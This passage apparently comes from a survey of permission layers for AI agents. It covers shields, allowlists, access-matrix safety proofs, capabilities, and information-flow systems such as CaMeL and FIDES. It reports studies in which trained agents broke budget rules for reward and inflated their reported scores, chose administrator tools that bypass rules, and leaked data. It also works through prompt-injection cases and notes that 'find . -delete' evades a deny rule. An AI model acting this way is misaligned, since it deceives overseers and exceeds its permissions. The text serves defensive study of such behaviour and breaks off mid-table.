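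In one experiment, mixing conflict-free tasks into the training slowed the agent's learning of violations but didn't prevent it. Only 25% of the training tasks had a conflict. In the rest, the agent had a large enough allowance to earn the full reward without a violation. At an early stage, this agent committed profitable violations in 18.8% of its attempts at the outside-service tasks, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained only on conflicts. After 128 updates to its weights, it committed them in 97.9% of its attempts at those tasks (47 of 48) and 83.3% of its attempts at the budget tasks.

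After training, the model also committed profitable violations in 32 of 36 attempts on nine outside-service tasks where the original model had broken no rules in 36 attempts. Shen chose these nine from a set of twelve because the original model had a clean record on them, so retesting it might have produced a few violations by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain 32.

A developer relying on ordinary measures of progress would have missed the problem. When the allowance was large, the trained agents completed more work than the original model without breaking the rules, so tests limited to those cases would have shown a better agent. On the software-repair tasks, however, the agent learned to raise its reported score while repairing less, and its violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48.

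### The same action with a different authorisation

Shen made two versions of each task to test whether an agent understood its permissions or had just learned to use the outside service less. The versions had the same jobs, tools, deadline and reward, but different allowances. The same series of requests could therefore break the rule in one version and comply with it in the other, with the same result and reward.

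All three agents in the table had the same 24 pairs of tasks. "Work done" is the value of the jobs an agent completed, on a scale where 1 means it completed every job.

| Result | Original model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, small allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, small allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Task completed safely, small allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
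| Work done, small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The agent trained with the penalty still did more when its allowance was larger, so it had not become cautious in general. In one paired comparison, it made 9 requests under the small allowance and completed 70.8% of the work. Under the large allowance, it started with the same four outside jobs, ran four more on a second account, and completed all the work with 17 requests.

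It also committed few profitable violations when tested on rules it had not seen in training. When each account had its own limit, it did so in 3 of 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the original model and 75 for the agent trained only on the task reward. It still broke a limit in 15 attempts, though most of these violations brought no extra reward.

A permission layer could handle these pairs without knowing the task. It would need the current allowance and the number of requests so far, both of which can be part of the state and history, and it would have to count correctly. If the total allowance was 9 but the layer mistakenly applied that limit to each account separately, it would have allowed all 17 requests in the run where the agent made 9 on one account and 8 on the other. This mistake might never show up with an agent that rarely used the second account, but training an agent to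 maximise output would probably expose it.

### How far the penalty's effect carried over

Shen also tested the agents on types of task they had not trained on. Both trained agents had practised only on software repair for the budget tasks, and only on budgets and outside services for the release tasks. In a release task, the agent finishes some work and gets a valid report and approval, but the owner then changes the rules. Although the work is still correct, the agent must renew the report and approval before publishing.

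| Test on new types of task | Original model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget tasks: profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Budget tasks: any violation | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Release tasks: completed safely | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Release tasks with changing permissions: completed safely | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The fall from 45.2% to 27.4% is a difference between two trained agents. On the budget tasks, the agent trained with the penalty overspent as often as the original model and made only slightly fewer profitable violations. The penalty mostly prevented the worsening caused by training on the task reward. On the first kind of release task, the agent trained with the penalty was clearly better than the other two, and all three completed all the work.

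A layer that tracked spending correctly and blocked anything over the limit would have prevented all violations on the budget tasks for all three agents. On a release task, it could have blocked publication of the work until the agent renewed a report, but it could not have renewed the report itself. Similarly, a layer can require a warning that the agent has never learned to write.

The penalty worked less well on an agent that had already learned to break the rules. Shen continued training one such agent in two ways. On the outside-service tasks, it broke the rules in 44 of 48 attempts after further training on the task reward alone, and in 34 of 48 after further training with the penalty.

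*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) also found that agents rewarded only for results broke procedural rules in nearly every run, and that penalties helped. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a penalty for destructive commands cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The small model trained for this test completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the test shows little about whether the penalty would make a capable agent complete fewer tasks. Agents trained with a penalty but no reward for completing the task learned to do nothing.

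### Training on harmless tasks

Shen's conflicting tasks rewarded violations, but an agent may also lose restraint when its training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues raised this concern about chat models in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested it on agents in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on ordinary examples of web browsing or programming, then gave them both ordinary and harmful tasks. Each cell shows the percentage before and after fine-tuning.

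| Model and field | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
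| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model carried out more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, partly because the models became more competent. A model that can hardly use a website will fail at harmful tasks too, and Qwen carried out four times as many harmful web tasks after fine-tuning even though it refused more of them. Competence doesn't explain the whole increase, because Llama completed no more of the ordinary programming tasks than before, yet carried out many more harmful ones and almost stopped refusing. These are all small or older models, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

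Other harmless training has had effects that a standard safety test would miss. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained models to answer factual questions with a search tool. Under normal conditions, the trained models refused harmful requests about as well as before. The Qwen model's refusal score was 92.5 with this training and 91.8 without it. But when something led the models to search before they could refuse, the trained ones made far more harmful searches. Their search safety score was up to about 69% lower than the original models' score. The researchers think this happened because the reward favoured searches that closely matched the question, whatever the question was.

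The effect can also be narrow and specific to certain settings, according to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026). In a test scenario, Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before fine-tuning on harmless records of tool use and in 15.5% afterwards.

Further training can also make a model worse at following ordinary instructions. In *InstructReplay* (2026), chat models fine-tuned on 9,600 factual questions with short answers became much worse at following instructions about format and content, such as a request to write a letter entirely in lowercase. The success rate fell by 11 percentage points for instructions about length, and by 55 or more for those about structure or specific content. A permission in a prompt is also an instruction that the model has to follow while doing something else, although the instructions in this study were not tool permissions.

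Further training does not always damage safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined publicly available fine-tuned models and found uneven losses, with general ability often declining more than safety. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models on programming tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming made two models cheat less than before on one such benchmark. On another, they cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time after ordinary training, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded cheating. What the training rewards seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further.

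Developers can also fine-tune a model for safety, but this may make it less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that one kind of safety training cut a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to avoid calling tools.

### Keeping the layer while retraining the agent

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, fine-tuned an agent while keeping an enforced layer in place. The layer was a fixed program that checked the agent's tool calls in simulated banking, travel and office work. For example, it blocked emails to anyone the user had not named. Yu recorded the agent's attempts at its tasks, some of which included planted malicious instructions, and used the layer's decisions to teach the agent which attempts to prefer.

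On tasks that Yu had kept out of the training data, the layer intervened in 39.2% of runs before this training and 8.8% afterwards. With the layer switched off, the proportion of runs with a forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, so the agent had learned to avoid some forbidden calls but still needed the layer.

Some of this restraint was simple avoidance. The agent almost entirely stopped sending money, even when the layer would have allowed it. Its success rate on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7% because it no longer created the calendar entries that some of them required. The layer had also classed some legitimate actions as violations, so the training data contained no approved examples of them.

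The agent could not learn about harms that the layer did not detect. The layer allowed payments to anyone already in the account's history, even if a planted instruction had requested the payment. Yu's measurements did not count such payments as violations, so the reported improvement does not cover them.

Yu trained the agent to comply with the layer, whereas a company with a new objective would train it to do something else. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) comes close to that situation by running differently trained programming models with the same tools in the same sandbox. But like Sankar and colleagues, it compares separate models, so other differences between the models could affect the results.

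No one appears to have published a test that keeps an enforced permission layer fixed while fine-tuning a language-model agent on a new objective. The *Snake* experiments did something similar in a small game, where four differently trained agents won almost equally often behind a strict shield. Shen's tasks would suit a larger test, because the software already detects violations and could block them instead of just recording them. Researchers could leave a known gap in the layer, such as limiting each account separately when the rule limits the total across accounts, and train the agent on the task reward. They could then compare how often the original and retrained agents use the gap, how often the layer blocks their requests, and how much work each completes within the rules.

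## Fixed tool lists and role permissions

An allowlist is a much simpler layer than a shield. Someone writes down the tools an agent may use, and a program refuses everything else. The program needs no model of the environment, so it suits office software that nobody could describe state by state. But it can't predict what a permitted action might lead to.

### Checking a tool call

A language model can't run a tool by itself. It writes a request with the tool's name and arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. The software around the model checks this request against the list. If the list permits the call, the software runs it and gives the model the result. Otherwise the software returns a refusal, and the model may try something else.

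Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, works this way. Instructions in the prompt can change what the model attempts, but not what the software allows. A permission rule can deny a call, allow it, or make the software ask the user. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so an allow rule cannot override a deny rule.

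A deny rule that names only a tool removes that tool from the model's view. The rule "Bash", for instance, hides the tool that runs shell commands. The narrower rule "Bash(rm *)" leaves the tool in place but blocks commands that start with "rm", which deletes files. This rule is easier to get around because the shell has other ways to delete files, such as "find . -delete", which doesn't match the pattern. Shield designers also have to choose between hiding an action and rejecting it later.

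### Tools, arguments, results and delegation

Permissions can limit a tool's arguments as well as access to the tool, so they can control whom the office assistant emails, not just whether it can send email. In *Progent* (2025), a system of permission rules for agents, each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls whose arguments meet certain conditions, and can specify what happens after a refusal. An administrator could allow the assistant to send email only to addresses inside the company. Whatever the task, this would stop the assistant from following a planted instruction to forward security reports to an outsider, but it would also stop it from answering clients.

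Limits on returned data apply after a tool has run. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends treating everything a tool returns as untrusted. Software can check the format of the data and remove embedded scripts before the agent uses it. A separate model can also read a web page and pass on only specific facts in a strict format. Some of these checks are exact, such as whether a field contains a date, but finding a hidden instruction in ordinary prose is much less reliable.

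An agent may also delegate part of its work to another agent. Surapani and colleagues argue that permissions should only narrow as agents hand them on. If each agent receives only permissions that the previous agent had, no later agent can gain a right that the first one lacked. However, this doesn't hold if the second agent has its own credentials. An assistant that can't delete records could ask a records agent to delete them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because the records agent uses its own authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it.

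All these limits depend on being able to tell what each tool does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that browser agents often act through clicks and keystrokes. A list that permits "click" permits both opening a message and deleting it. One research system therefore checks the web requests that the clicks produce, because they reveal more about what the agent is doing.

### What a role adds

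Del Rosario and colleagues distinguish the tools an agent needs at one step from the kinds of action it should ever be able to take. In their example, an agent calculates a total and then emails it. During the first step it should have only the calculator, so that a planted instruction can't make it send anything. The permissions for each step depend on the plan, and therefore on the task. The agent's role, such as research analyst or compliance reviewer, limits the kinds of action it can take, and this limit stays the same for every task.

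If R is the role ceiling and T is the set of permissions for the current step, the agent may use only what is in both:

permitted now = R ∩ T

The ceiling still holds if the software gets T wrong. If the research analyst's role excludes payments, no mistaken plan can authorise one.

Like any fixed set of permissions, the ceiling avoids under-grants only if it allows more than most tasks need. If the office assistant deletes old newsletters once a year, its role must include deletion all year.

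### The access matrix

Permissions also change as people create and share files, so an administrator who has checked today's list may still want to know whether someone could later obtain a forbidden right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formulated this question mathematically in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

They described permissions with an *access matrix*, which has a row for each *subject* (a user or a running program) and a column for each *object*, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists one subject's rights over one object.

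| | Payroll file | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | own, read | read |
| Office assistant | none | own, read |

A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, then carries out a list of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A typical command lets owners share their files:

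if "own" is in (owner, file), then add "read" to (friend, file)

Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could ever put a given right into a cell that lacked it. If none can, the matrix is safe for that right. This is a safety property in the sense used earlier, because any breach happens when a command adds the right. The test covers every sequence of commands and doesn't require knowing anyone's purpose, so a matrix that passes stays safe whatever task an agent pursues.

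The matrix above isn't safe for "read", because the finance manager can share the payroll file with the assistant. That may not worry anyone who trusts the manager. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. Li and Tripunitara showed in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* that this can give the wrong answer, because other subjects might pass a right through a trusted subject who does nothing. They instead keep trusted subjects in the matrix and assume that those subjects issue no commands.

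### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer their question for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof shows how to build an access matrix that imitates any Turing machine:

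- Each subject represents one cell of the tape. A right that the subject holds over itself records the symbol in that cell.
- Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- One subject also holds a right that represents the machine's current state. This marks the cell the machine is reading.
- Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. If the rule is "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p", the command checks for the rights q and X, replaces X with Y, deletes q and gives p to the subject on the left.
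- When the machine moves beyond the part of the tape it has used, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can apply at any time, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's steps. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right can appear could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

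The backward search used for shields always finishes because its model has a fixed, finite number of states. It doesn't help here because these commands can keep creating subjects forever.

An ordinary office may still be able to check its permissions despite this result. Harrison and colleagues stressed that designers can prove particular systems safe, and that they should look for restricted kinds of system that an algorithm can check. But they also showed that even for one fixed set of commands, there may be no algorithm that works for every starting matrix.

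### Systems that can be checked

One restriction is to forbid commands that create subjects or objects. The number of possible matrices is then finite, but just 3 rights, 10 subjects and 20 objects give 600 yes-or-no entries and so 2⁶⁰⁰ matrices. Harrison and colleagues proved that deciding safety under this restriction is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the hardest cases take exponential time.

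They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Tripunitara and Li later showed, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, that the proof wrongly left out deletions, but they repaired it and the result stands. The restriction is too severe for most purposes. A command can create a file or record its owner, but not both, so a new file has no owner at first.

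The *take-grant model* is more useful. It represents permissions as a network of arrows, each labelled with the rights that one point has over another. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a response to the result of Harrison and colleagues. It has only four rules:

- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y holds.
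- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
- Create: x can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up its own rights over another point.

The model is quick to check because, among active users, rights can travel against the arrows. Suppose that a manager agent has the "grant" right over a mail agent, and that the mail agent has the right to use the mail server. The manager has no right to take anything from the mail agent, but the two can still cooperate:

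1. The manager creates an empty folder, with "take" and "grant" rights over it.
2. The manager gives the mail agent the "grant" right over the folder.
3. The mail agent gives its right to use the mail server to the folder.
4. The manager takes that right from the folder.

A similar method works for "take" arrows. So if every point is an active user, a right can spread to exactly those users connected to a current holder by a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A program can find these users by following the arrows once, in time proportional to the size of the network. If the network also contains passive objects such as files, the direction of the arrows sometimes matters, but the test is just as fast.

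The test assumes that everyone cooperates. This is a sensible worst case for agents that read untrusted text, since prompt injection could make any of them cooperate. Snyder also showed how to find the smallest number of users needed to pass on a right. For agents, this would be the number an attacker has to deceive, which is two in the example.

The check is fast, and its guarantee holds for every task, because the system limits what the rules can express. "Take" applies to every right the other party holds, so an administrator can't let the manager take reading rights but not deletion rights, or require someone's approval first. Each such condition would be a new rule, and the proof covers only the original four.

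Some systems can be checked even when users can create files without limit. Li and Tripunitara studied one, the Graham–Denning scheme, an early system in which owners control access to their files and can transfer ownership. An algorithm can check its safety in time proportional to the cube of the input's size. The impossibility result applies to the general model, in which designers can invent any commands they like. Li and Tripunitara wanted to correct a common belief that no algorithm can check systems in which owners decide who gets access.

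| System | What it gives up | Time needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| General access matrix | Nothing | No algorithm works for every case |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Growth | Probably exponential in the worst case |
| Take-grant | Custom rules and conditions | Proportional to the size of the network |
| Graham–Denning | Custom commands | At most the cube of the input's size |
| Fixed allowlist | All changes | A single lookup |

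A fixed allowlist is the extreme case because it has no commands, so its access matrix never changes. But many lists described as fixed do change. In Claude Code, for example, a user who approves a shell command can make the approval permanent for that command in that project. In access matrix terms, making the approval permanent is a command that adds a right. An agent that can install tools or edit its own permission file has such commands too.

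### An interpreter on the list

The access matrix records who holds a right but not how they use it. This matters most when the tool list includes an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Programming agents usually need one.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that uses only approved tools. The agent runs an approved program and, if that program finishes, passes dangerous code to an approved interpreter. Checking the tools' names would not catch this, because the dangerous code is in the data passed to the interpreter. No algorithm can predict in every case whether the first program will finish, so none can always predict whether the dangerous code will run. Limits on time and memory make prediction possible, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

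They also prove that a checker can't block every program equivalent to a given dangerous one without also blocking some harmless programs. A finite list of forbidden programs always misses some equivalent versions, because there are infinitely many ways to write the same program, as with the commands for deleting files.

The paper's title claims more than its proofs show. The proofs rule out an exact test, but a layer can be safe without being exact. An administrator can take the interpreter off the list, though this also stops the agent from running harmless code. A monitor can instead let the code run and refuse each attempt to delete a file. The monitor doesn't need to predict what the code will do, but it must control every way the code could reach the files.

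### Permitted tools in combination

The office assistant is allowed to read the payroll file to answer a question about overtime, and to send email to arrange a lunch. If it reads the payroll file and then emails the contents to a stranger, a permission list applied to one call at a time allows both steps. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes this general problem, in which a series of authorised calls achieves more than any of the rules was meant to permit.

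Reviewing the combinations by hand soon becomes impractical. An agent with 30 tools has 435 pairs of tools (30 × 29 ÷ 2) and 24,360 ordered sequences of three different tools (30 × 29 × 28). For the 82 tools in the *HANDBOOK.md* benchmark, the figures are 3,321 and 531,360. These counts exclude the arguments, which often determine whether a call is harmful.

Most combinations don't matter, and an administrator can find many of the worst ones by labelling each tool. Suppose that 8 of the 30 tools can read private data and 5 others can send data outside the company. Only 40 pairs combine the two abilities, and the administrator can find them by labelling 30 tools instead of judging all 435 pairs. The rule against sending after reading blocks all 40, but it also blocks harmless messages unless the software can track which data went into them.

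Researchers faced a similar problem with phone apps. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) cites an earlier Android study that examined 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs of them for risky communication. The paper applies the same approach to *skills*, which are packages users install to extend what an agent can do. With agents, the outcome also depends on the model. Given the same risky combination of skills, Anthropic's Claude Haiku issued the whole chain of calls, Claude Sonnet refused, and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only the download. A check based only on which skills are installed together would give the same result for all three models.

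Some leaks don't involve a sending tool. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gives each agent six ordinary tools and a harmless request, with no attacker involved. Each tool returns information that reveals little by itself, but the agent can combine the results into a sensitive conclusion that the task doesn't require. For example, an office assistant planning a rota might see a colleague's weekly clinic appointments and a claim for hospital parking, and mention in its answer that the colleague seems to be ill. The leak occurs in the answer, not in a tool call that a fixed tool list could block.

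A company could give the reading tools to one agent and the sending tools to another. This helps only if the first agent can't pass what it reads to the second. Franco and Gershenson prove more generally that agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing the permissions of all a company's agents together before deployment to find such combinations. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent permissions and concluded that limiting combined permissions is still one of the main unsolved problems.

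### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

If a list includes both a limited tool and a more powerful one, the model decides which to use. Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of Yang and colleagues' 544 simulated scenarios.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the normal enrolment tool and received a message that the service was temporarily unavailable. It then used an administrator's tool that bypasses all the enrolment rules, although it could have retried the first tool or tried two other normal ones.

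The researchers designed the simulation to produce such moments. Every modest tool failed on its first call and worked on the next, while the powerful tools worked at once. They counted a scenario against a model if the model used a powerful tool within five turns while a modest one remained untried. The 30% figure therefore includes reactions to deliberate errors, and it would probably be lower if every tool had worked the first time. Models most often chose tools that gave them administrator's powers or skipped a safety check. They less often chose tools that affected more people or systems than necessary.

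Yang and colleagues then added instructions to prefer the least powerful tool, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry tools at the same level before moving up. The instructions reduced the use of powerful tools on three small Qwen models, but the effect weakened once the less powerful tools began to fail, which is when the third instruction should have helped.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their use of needlessly powerful tools either. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but that model's use of such tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A second model's use of them rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because enrolling a student is a harmless request and the user had made all the tools available.

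Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers rewarded models for finishing tasks with less powerful tools and penalised them for switching to more powerful ones too soon. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The best of the three models still used a needlessly powerful tool in 18.9% of scenarios.

A fixed list of only the modest tools would have reduced the rate to zero for every model. The agents could still have completed every task, since each modest tool could do the whole job and worked on the second call. But the researchers deliberately excluded tasks that require a powerful tool. A real registrar may occasionally need the administrator's tool to correct a record that the normal tools can't change. If the list includes that tool for this purpose, the agent can also use it for a routine enrolment whenever the normal service is briefly down.

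## Capabilities and limits on where data may flow

The enrolment agents could misuse the administrator's tool because it stayed on their list whatever they were doing. A system can instead give a program each right separately, when the program needs it. Dennis and Van Horn described this idea in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* and called such a right a capability.

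A program that works with capabilities starts with no rights. It can use a resource only if it created the resource or another program gave it a token for that resource. It can pass on the token or a weaker version of it. For example, an office assistant that may read and edit a calendar could give a scheduling program a token that only allows reading. The scheduler can't turn this token into one that allows editing, and it can't open a second calendar just by knowing its name.

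This guarantee holds for every task because the program can't reach anything it wasn't given. But someone still has to choose what to give it, and the smallest sufficient set depends on the task.

### The compiler that erased the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) uses a "nearly true story" to explain why capabilities might be necessary. The story is about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used it in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

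The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy could not find a satisfactory check to add to the compiler. It couldn't reject every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. Rejecting only the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, but it became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose.

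The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources.

With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the customer would give it a token for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides named after Hardy's paper, shows how to do much the same on an ordinary operating system. The program that launches the compiler opens the output file using its own limited rights, then passes the open file to the compiler, which never handles a file name.

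### An assistant that reads strangers' mail

The office assistant also acts for its user while handling material from other people. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, the assistant can carry it out with the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content causes an agent to act with its user's authority.

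The problem is harder to fix for the assistant than for the compiler. The compiler received the file name separately from its other inputs, so a token could replace the name, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Giving it a token for sending email doesn't help much, because it needs that token to answer the user's clients, and the stranger's text can influence how it uses the token.

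The assistant also cannot ignore every instruction it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising an issue on GitLab, finds that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from, and using both in the check before a tool call. Rajani, Garg and Rezk found a related connection in programming languages. Their paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relates this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results.

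### Labels that travel with data

An information-flow label records two facts about a piece of data: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. When software combines two pieces, x and y, into a new piece z, it computes the new label from the old ones:

z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

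Labels are more precise than the rule against sending email after reading a file. Even after the assistant opens the payroll file, a system with labels can determine that a lunch invitation contains nothing from that file and allow the assistant to send it.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies such labels to agents under the name "capabilities", although they are records attached to data rather than tokens that grant a right. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request that the office assistant could receive. The user asks it to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

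A language model called the planner sees this request but never the notes. It writes a short program, roughly like this one:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = read_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The "reader" is a second language model that extracts facts from untrusted text and has no tools. The split between two models comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and keeps a record for every value. Suppose Bob, Carol and the user can all read and edit the notes, and the document is a budget that only Bob and the user may read.

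| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Meeting notes | User, Bob, Carol |
| address | Meeting notes, through the reader | User, Bob, Carol |
| title | Meeting notes, through the reader | User, Bob, Carol |
| document | Budget file, chosen using the notes | User, Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's rule to these records. Suppose the rule for sending email permits a call if the user supplied the address, or if every recipient may already read everything in the message. The address came from the notes, but Bob may already read the budget, so the interpreter sends it to him.

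If an attacker has edited the notes to list their own address as Bob's, the reader returns that address. In Willison's original design, the assistant would then have sent the budget to the attacker. In CaMeL, the interpreter detects that the address didn't come from the user and that its owner isn't allowed to read the budget, so it refuses the call or asks the user.

If the attacker instead replaces the budget's title with the payroll file's, the interpreter stops the email because Bob isn't allowed to read that file. But if the attacker names another document that Bob is allowed to read, the email goes out with the wrong attachment. The rule protects secrets but doesn't ensure that the assistant does its job correctly.

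The attacker can't add a step to the program in either case, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such designs, analyzes a similar example involving an email. A planted instruction could not change the subject or body, which didn't depend on untrusted text, but the recipient's address stayed marked as untrusted.

### What is fixed and what the task supplies

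The rules for each tool, the interpreter and the method for labelling incoming data all exist before the user asks for anything. Only the program depends on the task. If the user next asks the assistant to summarise the budget, the planner writes a new program, and the interpreter applies the same rules to it.

*CapLite* (2026), which reran CaMeL on a benchmark, describes a separate set of rules for each of the benchmark's groups of applications, so people write the rules once per group rather than once per task. In other systems, a model also writes the permission rules for each request, so its mistakes can change what the agent is allowed to do. In CaMeL, the fixed rules still apply when the planner writes a bad program.

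Because the program exists before any tool runs, software can also check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns each program into a finite model and searches all its possible paths. One of its rules forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without the security team's approval. CaMeLoT detects a missing approval before the first step and prompts the planner to repair the program, whereas CaMeL would detect it only on reaching the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation.

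An analysis of the whole program can also check that something good eventually happens, such as an open incident ticket getting closed. A monitor that only watches a run and stops it can't enforce this. However, the analysis can reject a safe program because its model includes repetitions of a loop that might never occur.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose one tool call at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data behind a placeholder, such as "email 1, body". The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool or have a second model summarise the hidden data.

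The planner can also request the hidden text. From then on, the software marks all the planner's decisions as untrusted, because the text might have influenced them. CaMeL differs mainly in that its planner can't revise its program after reading the data.

Costa and colleagues assigned one of three rules to each of 27 tools. Under the first, the office assistant may delete email only if the planner hasn't seen untrusted text. Under the second, it may send email if that condition holds, or if every recipient may already read the contents and the message contains no untrusted link. Opening a link can send data to whoever controls the website. The third rule, which applies to adding people to a calendar event, requires both of the conditions for sending email.

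These rules stay the same for every task, but what they allow depends on what the agent has already done in the run. For example, the rule against sending after reading blocks a send only if a read came first.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which the data that tools return may contain planted instructions. It has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack messaging workspace.

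In tests by Costa and colleagues, an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o carried out 152 planted tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. The zero is partly a result of how the researchers labelled the data. AgentDojo doesn't say which data are trustworthy, so they marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore couldn't miss an attack, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing which types attackers will use.

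The next table shows how many ordinary tasks agents running OpenAI's o1 model completed when not under attack. A task is "data-dependent" if no single sequence of tool calls would work for all possible data.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
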